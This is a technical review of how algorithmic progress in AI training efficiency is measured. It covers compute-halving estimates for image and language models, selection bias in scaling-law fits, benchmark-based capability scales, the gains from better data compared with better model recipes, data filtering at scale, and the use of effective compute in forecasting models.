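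Hernandez and Brown trained later architectures from open-source code and recorded how many epochs (passes through the training images) each needed to match AlexNet. Multiplying the epochs by the number of images and the operations per image gives the training compute. The most efficient model, EfficientNet-b0 from 2019, needed 22 times fewer epochs and half as many operations per epoch, so it used 44 times less compute.

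A 44-fold fall is 5.46 halvings, because 2^5.46 ≈ 44. Over seven years, or 84 months, that is one halving every 15.4 months. Hernandez and Brown report a halving time of 16 months, or an improvement of about 1.7× a year.

The ratio is sensitive to the threshold. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. The learning-rate schedule mattered even more. Many of the newer models first matched AlexNet at exactly epoch 31, when the original schedule cut the learning rate tenfold. Smoothing the schedule often raised the measured efficiency by 2× to 4×, with little effect on the final accuracy. Much of this uncertainty is hard to see in a yearly rate, since halving or doubling the 44× would only change the rate to 1.6× or 1.9×.

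Hernandez and Brown repeated the measurement at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a later image model, to check whether the rate depended on accuracy, and found a halving time of 17 months. The rate varied much more between tasks. In translation, a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 system with 61× less compute, a halving time of six months. In the video game Dota, OpenAI's second training run needed 5× less compute than its first, a halving every 25 days over two months. Hernandez and Brown warn that the Dota figure reflects one team improving its own system rather than the progress of a whole field.

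They also warn that the method misses progress on capabilities that did not exist at the start. It starts from the first system to reach the threshold, so it leaves out the advances that made that system possible. No classifier before AlexNet had reached its accuracy, and scaling one up to do so might have taken an enormous amount of compute. They therefore think that 44× may greatly understate progress in image classification. They also suggest that DQN, an early game-playing method, could have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go equally well. Where such a comparison would give an extremely large ratio, they recommend studying the whole curve of performance against compute.

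Hernandez and Brown then estimated the growth in effective compute. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by the 25× efficiency gain up to 2018, which gave a 7.5-million-fold increase. They call this step speculative. It applies a ratio measured at the performance of a 2012 model to training runs 300,000 times as large, which is valid only if the ratio is a constant multiplier.

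### A scaling law that includes the date

The most influential estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The paper starts with more than 400 models that have published perplexities on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank, three standard text datasets. About 231 of them had all the necessary information. The main analysis drops about 50 of those by using at most three models per paper, so that no single paper counts too heavily.

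These models rarely reach the same loss, so the method does not compare them in pairs. It adds the date to Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. A model with N parameters and D training tokens, published in year Y, has an effective size and an effective amount of data:

N_eff = N·exp(g_N·(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D·exp(g_D·(Y − Y₀))

Here Y₀ is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of efficiency in using parameters and data. The loss is then

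L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

A statistical fit finds the growth rates together with the other constants. Because training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D, and the halving times combine as

1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

For example, if the parameters needed for a given loss halved every 24 months and the data every 12 months, the compute would halve every 8 months.

The constant-multiplier assumption comes from the two exponential factors. Their product, exp((g_N + g_D)·(Y − Y₀)), is the speedup over the reference year. It depends only on the date, so a model with one million parameters gets the same speedup as one with 100 billion. The exponents α and β are also the same for a recurrent network from 2014 and a Transformer from 2023. If a new architecture has a better exponent, the fit can only represent its advantage as faster progress over time, averaged over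 the model sizes in the dataset.

The study tested this assumption against alternatives by comparing about 90 versions of the formula. It left out one model at a time, fitted each version to the rest and predicted the missing one. In the preferred version, A and B differ between the text collections, while the exponents and growth rates are shared. This version explains about 91% of the variation in the held-out models, and versions in which the exponents change over time explain 88% to 91%. The data are therefore compatible with a constant multiplier, but they don't rule out a speedup that grows with scale.

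The formula also assumes a constant rate of progress. When the study let the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year between 2016 and 2020, progress looked clearly faster after the change only when that year was 2017, when the Transformer was introduced. For the other years the difference was usually slight, and the study concludes there is no strong evidence of a sharp acceleration.

Both the March 2024 preprint and the later conference version give a halving time of about eight months in their abstracts, but their detailed results differ:

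| Version | Fits used | Median halving time | Interval | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Preferred | 8.4 months | 4.5–14.3 (95%) | 2.7× (1.8–6.3) |
| Preprint | Ten best | 7.8 months | 1.5–17.6 (95%) | 2.9× (1.6–256) |
| Conference | Preferred | 6.1 months | 3.3–11.3 (90%) | 3.9× (2.1–12) |
| Conference | All compared | 7.5 months | 1.7–22.5 (95%) | 3.0× (1.4–133) |

The preprint's abstract gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The conference abstract gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which is much wider despite the lower confidence level. The conference version is inconsistent about its two medians, since a figure gives 7.5 months for the preferred fit and 6.1 for the combined ones. In Epoch AI's 2026 review *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, attributes the wider interval to updated data. He also mentions a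 bug in the study's code that hardly changed the results.

How certain the estimate looks depends on which interval is cited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites progress of roughly 2× to 6× a year from "a 2024 study", which matches the preprint's preferred fit. The conference abstract's interval would give 1.5× to 64× a year.

### Which years the 22,000× covers

The study's best-known number is a total gain of about 22,000× from 2014 to 2023. The paper starts the calculation in 2014 because that is the year of the earliest model with known training compute, though people often give the number for 2012 to 2023, the span of the dataset. Nine years contain 14.4 halvings of 7.5 months each, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000.

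| Halving time | Total gain over 9 years | Total gain over 11 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 months | 214,000× | 3.3 million× |
| 7.5 months | 22,000× | 199,000× |
| 8 months | 12,000× | 93,000× |

Spreading 22,000× over eleven years instead of nine would lower the yearly rate from 3.0× to 2.5×. The table also shows that the total is unstable, since the two medians in the conference version, 6.1 and 7.5 months, imply totals that differ by a factor of about ten over nine years.

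The 22,000× figure is extrapolated from the fitted rate. The paper notes that its dataset contains no gain as large as even 10,000×. Observing one would require an early model trained with a very large amount of compute, and such models probably don't exist. The paper also warns that the calculation ignores scale. A tokenizer or hyperparameter setting that helps small models may stop helping larger ones, and a recent method may give small models little or no benefit. The paper therefore does not claim that modern methods would let a tiny model match a huge one.

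Experiments confirm that the yearly rate depends on scale. For a frontier budget, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain from 2012 to 2023 of 6,930× in the first version of their paper and 3,360× in the latest, or 2.2× and 2.1× a year. They attribute most of the gain to the Transformer and the Chinchilla allocation. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* interpolates a gain of 155× from the same work at about 10^18 FLOPs, or 1.6× a year. The innovations and years are the same at both budgets, so no single yearly rate describes both.

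### When better laboratories choose different amounts of data

The scaling law with a date term also assumes that all models published at the same time use equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some laboratories have better algorithms than others, and that laboratories choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work.

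To show the effect, Whitfill leaves out the parameter term and the floor, which turns the scaling law into a straight-line relation between logarithms:

ln L = ln B − β·ln D − β·g_D·(Y − Y₀) − β·ε

The new quantity ε measures how much better a laboratory's algorithms are than the average for that year. It isn't in the dataset, so the fit has to omit it. The estimated rate of progress, g_D, is the coefficient of time divided by the coefficient of ln D.

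If the laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, their low losses make data look more effective than it is, so the fit overestimates β and underestimates the rate of progress. Both errors reverse if those laboratories use less data than others. The same applies to model size.

Whitfill thinks the correlation between dataset size and algorithm quality could plausibly be positive or negative. A company with a large dataset probably also has skilled engineers and good algorithms. But a company whose algorithms are far ahead might release the best model without an enormous dataset, and so would have little reason to pay for one.

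Simulations of this error used the dataset's real publication years and dataset sizes, with a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when algorithm quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much laboratories differ within a year, which nobody has measured, so Whitfill assumed a value.

Whitfill also offers a rough argument that the published rate is about nine times too high. Experiments with fixed algorithms, where selection cannot occur, give a β of about 0.37, while the fit to published models gives about 0.04. Since the rate is a coefficient divided by β, a β nine times too small would make the rate nine times too large. In the 2026 review, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

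Whitfill presents the ninefold figure as a first pass, and it is probably much too high because the two values of β describe different things. In the experiments, β applies to the reducible loss. *Algorithmic progress in language models* generally sets the floor to zero, because its data determine the floor poorly, so its β applies to the whole loss. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, increasing the data for a 10-billion-parameter model from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens lowers the loss from 2.50 to 2.19. The exponent for this change is 0.28 in a formula with a floor of 1.69, but only 0.06 in a formula without a floor.

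Leaving out the floor shrinks β and the coefficient of time in the same proportion, so their ratio hardly changes. This agrees with the study's finding that including a floor made little difference to the halving time. The small β is therefore weak evidence of selection bias. Whitfill's simulations are a better reason for caution, since they show that a moderate correlation could double the estimated rate or cut it by more than half. Whitfill's preferred remedy is experiments that assign algorithms and compute independently.

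### One capability scale for many benchmarks

Perplexity on WikiText says little about what recent models can do, and most newer benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoid both problems by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(s·(C − d))

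where C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s determines how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A fit to 1,324 scores finds all the values of C, d and s together. Overlaps link the benchmarks, since a model that took both an easy and a hard test shows how far apart they are. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, is at 2.65.

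The second step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k·ln F + b

The slope k is the gain in capability from more compute, and the intercept b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

Ho and colleagues estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes. Models in one family share a training recipe, so better algorithms cannot be mistaken for the effect of more compute. This removes one source of the bias that Whitfill described. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives

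exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6× a year

Small differences in k have a large effect on the estimated rate because k is in the exponent. The first two Llama families have k values of 0.18 and 0.20, which give rates of 5× and 4× a year. Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives 20×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of this third value but had no strong reason to exclude it. With the statistical error included, the rate could be between 1× and 50× a year. The choice of models also affects the central estimate, which rose to 9× when Ho and colleagues followed the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones.

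All of these rates assume that k stays the same while b rises. On a plot of capability against the logarithm of compute, progress then moves a straight line to the left without tilting it, and the speedup is the same at every budget. Progress could also change k. If the old recipe has slope k₁ and the new one has slope k₂, and their lines cross at compute F₀, the speedup for a new model trained with compute F is

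S = (F/F₀)^(k₂/k₁ − 1)

This is another case of a changed exponent. For example, suppose k rises from 0.168 to 0.180 and the lines cross at 10^21 FLOPs. The new recipe then has no advantage at 10^21 FLOPs, but a speedup of 1.4× at 10^23 and 1.9× at 10^25. Detecting such a change would require measuring k to within a few percent, but k ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three Llama families. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the compute needed might fall faster at 10^25 FLOPs than at 10^21, and that they have too little data to test this.

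### Why recent estimates range from 1.6× to 60×

Another way to avoid choosing a formula is to fix a capability level and plot the training compute of each new model that reaches it with less compute than any earlier model. Scher does this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Each capability level gives a separate line, whose slope is a yearly rate. The median slope is 16× a year, but an average weighted by Scher's judgement of each level is about 60×, so the choice of average changes the rate almost fourfold.

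Individual lines can be far off because they rest on few models. In an extreme example from Ho's review, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Treated as a trend, that is a fivefold gain every month, or about 244-million-fold (5^12) a year. This rate is far too high because both companies had been working on their models for much longer than a month.

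Three other estimates use different evidence. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score fell 5× to 10× a year. It attributes about 3× a year to better algorithms, after restricting the data to open models to limit the effect of competition on prices and removing the fall in hardware prices. This figure measures savings in the compute for running a model, which can improve at a different rate from the compute for training it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026. The most recent figure, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), combines the estimate from inference prices with three estimates for training.

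| Estimate | Measured at | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | GPT-2-level loss, same data | 1.6× | |
| *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | GPT-2 level, with better data | 2.2× | |
| Cunningham and colleagues | GPT-2-level loss | 2.5× | |
| Tadepalli | Four estimates combined | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Benchmark scores, inference | 3× | |
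| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark scale | 6× | 1–50 |
| Scher | Benchmark index | 16× to 60× | |

The lower rates mostly come from measuring loss in small models, and the higher ones from the benchmark scores of recent large models. These groups differ in several ways at once. Larger models benefit more from methods whose speedup grows with compute. Training that prepares a model for the tested tasks, including training on better data, also raises benchmark scores. Post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length, can raise these scores considerably, but published compute figures mostly leave it out.

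Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, widens the gap further. The small model's training compute does not include the compute used to train the larger one, so it overstates the saving. Ho and colleagues exclude models they believe to be distilled, but companies often don't disclose distillation.

Scher's overall expectation is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. In Ho's review, the error bars of published estimates for pre-training run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Ho based this guess on judgement rather than a fit, and says it might change from day to day.

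A rate of 10× a year is hard to extend back to 2019. It would imply a ten-million-fold gain by 2026, whereas Cunningham and colleagues give 700× for reaching GPT-2's loss. Ho raises a similar doubt by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model released almost six years later. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Progress may have sped up recently, but scale-dependent methods would also produce a much smaller gain at GPT-2's scale.

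A more direct comparison in Ho's review gives a lower figure, 2× to 5× a year. The open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The review uses the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much more compute the older methods would have needed for the same result. The estimate still depends on one benchmark and on an extrapolated curve.

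Some evidence suggests even slower progress on particular tasks. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 saved models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that models typically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, a limit fitted to earlier models also described later ones, predicting the share of models below it with an error under 2%. If the compute needed for a given score fell severalfold every year, the limit should have risen noticeably wherever scores still had room to improve. The limit did rise steadily in mathematical reasoning, so the rate of progress depends on the task even at a fixed compute budget.

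## Better data or better model recipes: speedups measured by benchmark scores

The observational estimates of yearly progress combine the effects of better data and better algorithms, because both have changed over time. An experiment can separate these effects by training old and new model recipes on both old and new text. It can't use training loss as the threshold, because losses on different training texts aren't comparable.

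### Why losses on different texts are not comparable

Some text is easier to predict than other text, so a model trained and tested on repetitive product pages may have a lower loss than one trained and tested on research papers and still be less capable. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which tests a way of selecting training documents, rules out comparing datasets by training loss for this reason. Datasets also differ in their scaling exponents and in the floors their loss curves approach.

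Tokenizers cause a separate problem because loss is an average per token, and a longer token carries more information. Dividing by the length of the text removes this effect:

bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

If one model has a loss of 3.0 nats per token with tokens averaging 4.5 bytes, and another has a loss of 2.0 with tokens averaging 3 bytes, both score 0.96 bits per byte and predict the text equally well.

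Testing every model on the same held-out text only partly solves the first problem. OpenAI has published such a comparison for 13 of its models, using a fixed dataset from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that. But a fixed text favours models trained on similar text, so a larger share of code in the training data could lower this loss without improving the models at anything else. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss also does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

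Many studies of training data therefore use a benchmark score as the threshold. Scores are noisier than losses, and the choice of benchmark partly determines which data look good.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

An experiment from September 2026 paired one published model recipe and one public corpus (a collection of training text) from each year between 2019 and 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and include the architecture, optimizer, initialization and learning-rate schedule. The corpora range from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb, for which a trained classifier picked out useful web pages. All runs used the same tokenizer, context length and batch size, and the five compute budgets went from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs.

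At each budget, the researchers trained several model sizes and chose the one with the lowest held-out loss, which is a fair comparison because these models share a corpus. They tuned the peak learning rate at five combinations of model size and data, then fitted a formula to predict it for other combinations. For OLMo-2, they used the published settings. They scored the models by their average on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. Every point on the scaling curves is an average over at least three random seeds.

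To find a multiplier, the researchers took the score that the older recipe or corpus reached at a given budget and looked for the smallest budget at which the newer one reached it. At 10^19 FLOPs the results were:

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Yearly gain | Gain over six years | Range (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recipe only | 1.24× | 3.7× | 2.8–4.6× |
| Corpus only | 1.51× | 12.0× | 9.3–15× |
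| Both together | 1.57× | 15× | 11–20× |

The researchers describe the data gain as 3.24 times the model gain, which is the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, where independent gains add, the data gain is 1.9 times the model gain.

The separate gains multiply to 44×, about three times the measured joint gain. The error bars don't explain the gap, since even the low ends of the two separate ranges multiply to 26×, above the high end of the joint range. The share of the joint gain due to data therefore depends on which change comes first. If both separate gains start from the 2019 combination, changing the corpus first leaves a gain of only 1.25× for the recipe, and data account for 92% of the joint gain on a log scale. Changing the recipe first leaves about 4× for the corpus, and data account for 52%.

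### When gains in score multiply in compute

The researchers nevertheless call the gains from better recipes and better data mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16×10^18 FLOPs and modeled each score as an average plus one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus. This additive model explains 88% of the variance, which slightly overstates how well it fits. With 13 free parameters for 49 scores, it would explain about a quarter of the variance even if the scores were random noise. The researchers also trained each combination with only one seed.

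Even perfectly additive scores would not guarantee that the speedups multiply. Suppose the score depends on compute C as

score = a + m + d + k·ln C

where m is the effect of the recipe and d the effect of the corpus. A better recipe then saves a factor of exp(m/k), better data save exp(d/k), and both together save exp((m + d)/k), which is the product. This works only because the score rises by the same amount for every tenfold increase in compute, whatever the recipe, corpus or budget.

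If the curve flattens as compute grows, the joint speedup is smaller than the product of the separate speedups. Suppose the 2019 baseline scores 30 at 10^17 FLOPs, 36 at 10^18 and 40 at 10^19, and two improvements each add 4 points at every budget. With either one alone, the model reaches 40 at 10^18 FLOPs, a speedup of 10×. With both, it reaches 40 at the budget where the baseline would score 32, about 2.2×10^17 FLOPs, so the joint speedup is 46× instead of 100×. If the curve is instead flat at small budgets, where models do little better than guessing, the joint speedup is larger than the product.

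A flattening curve could therefore explain some of the gap between 44× and 15×. Real interactions could explain the rest despite the 88%, which describes the whole grid. The joint gain depends only on the grid's oldest and newest combinations, and a poor fit there would hardly change the overall percentage.

### What a benchmark rewards

Two results show how much the choice of threshold matters. The Pile, which combines 22 sources, including medical papers, program code and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Little of that material helps with English multiple-choice questions, so a coding benchmark might have ranked the Pile higher. The GPT-NeoX recipe scored below GPT-2 at 10^19 FLOPs but had a lower held-out loss on FineWeb-Edu, so it was better by that measure. The researchers suspect noise in the benchmark scores. Their multipliers for the Pile and GPT-NeoX also rely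 on extrapolation.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* measures the effect of the benchmark directly. Its method, BETR, ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the top 10%. The study trained 53 models on each dataset, fitted bits per byte on each benchmark as a function of model size and tokens, and converted the result into accuracy. On the web corpus Nemotron-CC, BETR gave these speedups over no filtering:

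| Benchmark | Speedup |
|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 10.4× |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 9.5× |
| MMLU | 5.2× |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 2.8× |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 1.8× |

Every row uses the same models and datasets. Filtering seems to help most when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in certain documents, as it is for school science.

Part of such a gain can come from specialization. On another web corpus, a BETR-trained model with 7 billion parameters scored 66.5 on the ten benchmarks that guided the filtering, compared with 64.8 for a model trained on data from a standard filter, DCLM-Baseline. On 39 other benchmarks, the BETR-trained model scored 44.2, compared with 46.3. The same dataset therefore gives a speedup on one set of tests and a slowdown on the other. Filtering guided by the 39 other benchmarks gave 65.0 on the original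 ten and 46.4 on the 39, slightly above DCLM-Baseline on both.

### Is most algorithmic progress data progress?

The 2026 experiment is close to one that Beren Millidge (2025) proposed in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Forecasters usually divide AI progress into more compute and better algorithms. Millidge argues that they should count data separately, because better data accounts for most of the recent progress they attribute to algorithms.

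The main example compares Llama 2 with the later Qwen3. According to Millidge, their architectures and training methods are almost the same, yet Qwen3 is far better, and matching it with Llama 2's data would take enormously more compute. Qwen3 trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-and-answer text, while Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Llama 2 might still be better at predicting old forum posts, but nobody tests for that. Millidge also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, much of it apparently from leading AI companies.

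Millidge presents this as a judgement from experience, calls the evidence "theoretically just vibes", and makes exceptions for advances such as reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The proposed test was to train models with recipes from 2022 and 2025 on data from both years, using the same compute. The 2026 experiment supports the prediction that data would matter more than recipes, but not the stronger claim that data matter far more than everything else. It also leaves out most of the data Millidge had in mind. Its corpora are largely different selections from the same web crawl, and it includes no expert-written answers and does not study synthetic data.

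Comparing finished models cannot show whether a speedup came from better data or a better recipe. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, points out that DeepMind's Gopher models from 2021 reach the same HellaSwag score as two model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, with about a tenth of the compute. The comment treats this as a gain made without distillation, synthetic data or benchmark-like text. But a reply notes that Gopher's training data had about 20 times as much text from books, so ordinary differences in data quality could explain the gap just as well as unpublished methods could.

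In Epoch AI's review, Anson Ho considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute, a ratio of about 33×. Ho also thinks better data explains recent progress better than scale-dependent algorithms do, because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. But some estimates of fast progress try to exclude distilled models, so Ho is not convinced that data alone can account for the measured rates of progress.

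Millidge's view is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that two scale-dependent changes explain most of the gain up to 2023. Gundlach's group measured loss on one collection of text, a method that cannot detect progress from better training data, while Millidge is mainly concerned with benchmark scores in later years.

### Does filtering help less in large runs?

The researchers warn that the data gain in the 2026 experiment may not carry over to large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one may be able to learn from nearly everything. They also think newer model recipes are valuable mainly because they keep training stable and affordable at scales where older recipes would fail, a benefit that small runs cannot show.

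The experiment may also understate the benefit of newer corpora's larger size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOPs uses about 5.8 billion tokens, fewer than the 9 billion in OpenWebText, so the larger corpora had no size advantage. A run of several trillion tokens, however, would have to repeat OpenWebText hundreds of times.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) compared raw web data with a filtered tenth of it for training models that learn from images and captions. Filtering helped in short runs, but its advantage shrank in longer runs because the model saw the same examples repeatedly. The two datasets gave equal results when the model had seen each filtered example about 32 times, and the raw data gave better results in the longest runs.

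Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found the same reversal in language models. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the web archive Common Crawl, applied five filters that kept between 2% and 50% of it, and trained a separate model for every combination of model size and training length. They compared the datasets by average loss on three fixed collections of text. At low compute the unfiltered sample was worst, but for models with 330 million parameters or more it eventually beat all five filters. Past that point the filtered data have no speedup ratio, because no amount of training on them reaches the best loss from the full sample.

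Unfiltered data takes longer to overtake filtered data when the sample is larger. A one-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered data needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample to outperform training on data selected by a common filter, and about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens. If the trend holds for 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, the crossover would come near 10^30 FLOPs. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining runs that Mohri and colleagues cite, so their result is no reason to stop filtering at current budgets.

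BETR's experiments suggest that the best filter loosens much earlier, even when no text repeats. The best percentage of Nemotron-CC to keep follows

F = 4×10^(-5)·C^0.25

which rises from about 4% at 10^20 FLOPs to 22% at 10^23. Extended further, the formula reaches 100% near 4×10^25 FLOPs. This is far below the 10^30 of Mohri and colleagues, but Nemotron-CC has already gone through some cleaning and contains synthetic text, so keeping all of it is a much milder choice than training on raw web pages. The power law also fits only four filtering levels, and the largest runs behind it used about 6×10^21 FLOPs.

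*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), however, varied the share of documents kept by a quality classifier and found no clear trend with compute after allowing for noise. The paper suggests that BETR's trend depends on extrapolation. Data selection would still help even if the best filter loosens as compute grows, since BETR kept an advantage over standard filters throughout the tested range. But a fixed multiplier measured with a strict filter in small runs probably overstates what the same filter would save in a large run.

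### Canon layers: a saving read from a noisy curve

Benchmark thresholds can also measure changes to a model's architecture. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) tests Canon layers, which mix each token's internal representation with those of the three tokens before it, using learned weights, and add the result to the token's representation. These layers add less than 0.2% more parameters. The tested models also use rotary position encoding on only a quarter of the usual dimensions, so the gain is the combined effect of both changes.

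Allen-Zhu trained Transformers with and without Canon layers on one or two trillion tokens, at two learning rates each. The threshold was the baseline's final MMLU score. The saving is the share of tokens left when the Canon model first reaches it:

| Parameters and tokens | Tokens saved | Speedup ratio | Ratio after smoothing the curve | Ratio after moving the target by one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
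| 8B, 1T | 27.7% | 1.38× | 1.34–1.39× | 1.36–1.51× |
| 3B, 1T | 32.0% | 1.47× | | |
| 1.3B, 1T | 25.5% | 1.34× | | 1.26–1.85× |
| 1.3B, 2T | 36.7% | 1.58× | 1.27–1.58× | |

MMLU scores jump by 2 or 3 points between checkpoints, more than the 1.8 points that separate the two 8B models at the end. The first checkpoint to pass the target may have passed it by chance, which would make the saving look too large. At 8B, averaging over up to 15 neighbouring checkpoints changes the ratio very little, so chance is not the main explanation for the saving. At 1.3B, the apparent rise from 1.34× to 1.58× in the longer run could disappear with smoothing.

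These results are fair evidence of a speedup of about 1.4× at 8B on this benchmark. Allen-Zhu sees no sign that it shrinks with model size, though three sizes are too few to establish a trend. In a linear-attention model, which keeps a fixed-size memory like an LSTM, the same layers saved 62% of tokens at 1.3B, 40% at 3B and 24% at 8B. The speedup for that architecture therefore fell with size, from 2.6× to 1.7× to 1.3×.

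Other thresholds would give different speedups. At 8B, the Canon Transformer improved on 10 of 13 standard tests; on the other three, including PIQA, it may have no speedup. In an earlier study of models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on only 100 billion tokens, differences between random seeds mostly hid the gain. So a benchmark can miss a real improvement in small runs, as well as exaggerate one.

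The speedup is smaller in time than in tokens because each step takes longer. The original code made each step about 13% slower, which would reduce the 1.38× token speedup at 8B to 1.22× in time. Newer code adds 2% to 3% to step time in tests on a 4B model, which would leave a speedup of about 1.35×.

### Targeted upsampling: where the count begins

A speedup also depends on where the counting starts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* that the loss on an individual token usually stays level, drops within a short stretch of training and then levels off again. The overall loss curve is smooth because it combines many such drops at different times. If a reference run shows when each drop happens, a later run can upsample (show more often) the examples the model is about to learn.

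In a test with synthetic data, training resumed from checkpoints at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps and continued for 10,000 steps. The new data mix moved ten percentage points of sampling probability from examples that the reference run had learned early to examples it would learn soon after the checkpoint. The model reached the target 2.32×, 3.42× and 5.58× as fast, respectively, as with the original data.

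These ratios count only the steps after the restart. If the target is the baseline's loss at the end of the 10,000 steps, the ratios for the whole run are very different:

| Restart at step | Ratio after the restart | Steps saved | Ratio for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.32× | 5,700 | 1.05× |
| 200,000 | 3.42× | 7,100 | 1.03× |
| 300,000 | 5.58× | 8,200 | 1.03× |

The ratio after the restart more than doubles, while the ratio for the whole run falls slightly. The flatter loss curve late in training probably contributes to the increase. Applying the method throughout a run could save more, but a single restart can't show how much.

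On real text, the gains were much smaller. With a 290-million-parameter mixture-of-experts model, upsampling from step 2,000 lowered validation loss 11% faster. A version that kept adjusting the data gave a 1.12× speedup over a run of 5 billion tokens, counted from when the adjustments began. Neither ratio includes the compute for the reference run that supplies the learning times or loss curves, although later runs on the same data could reuse them.

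## How speedup estimates enter AI forecasts and compute limits

A forecast of AI capabilities has to combine the growth in physical training compute with the growth in what each unit of compute achieves. Forecasters usually multiply the two and call the product effective compute. If a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOPs, and training methods have become four times as efficient since some reference year, the run counts as 4×10^25 effective FLOPs, the amount the reference year's methods would have needed for the same result. If the efficiency gain was measured at a different scale from the run, the product is correct only if the gain is a constant multiplier.

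### The multiplier in two forecasting models

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the world economy, uses the equation

C(t) = Q(t)·S(t)

Here Q is the usable stock of computing hardware, measured in FLOPs per year, and S is the number of effective FLOPs that each physical FLOP is worth. S usually starts at 1 and grows with spending on software research, I:

(dS/dt)/S = θ·S^(-φ)·I^λ

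If φ is positive, improvements get harder to find as they accumulate. Another factor slows growth as S approaches a maximum that the user chooses.

The share of work tasks that AI can automate rises linearly with the logarithm of the effective compute in the largest training run, from a lower threshold to full automation. If those two points are five orders of magnitude apart, each tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI automate another fifth of the tasks it could not do at the start. The effect is the same whether the increase comes from more chips or better algorithms.

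S depends on time and research spending but not on the size of the training run, so an algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10^20 FLOPs also doubles it at 10^28. *GATE*'s introduction acknowledges this limitation, which matters most when a user models a slowdown in hardware growth. Some past efficiency gains came from larger training budgets. Gains of that kind would shrink or stop in a slowdown, but the model would still include them.

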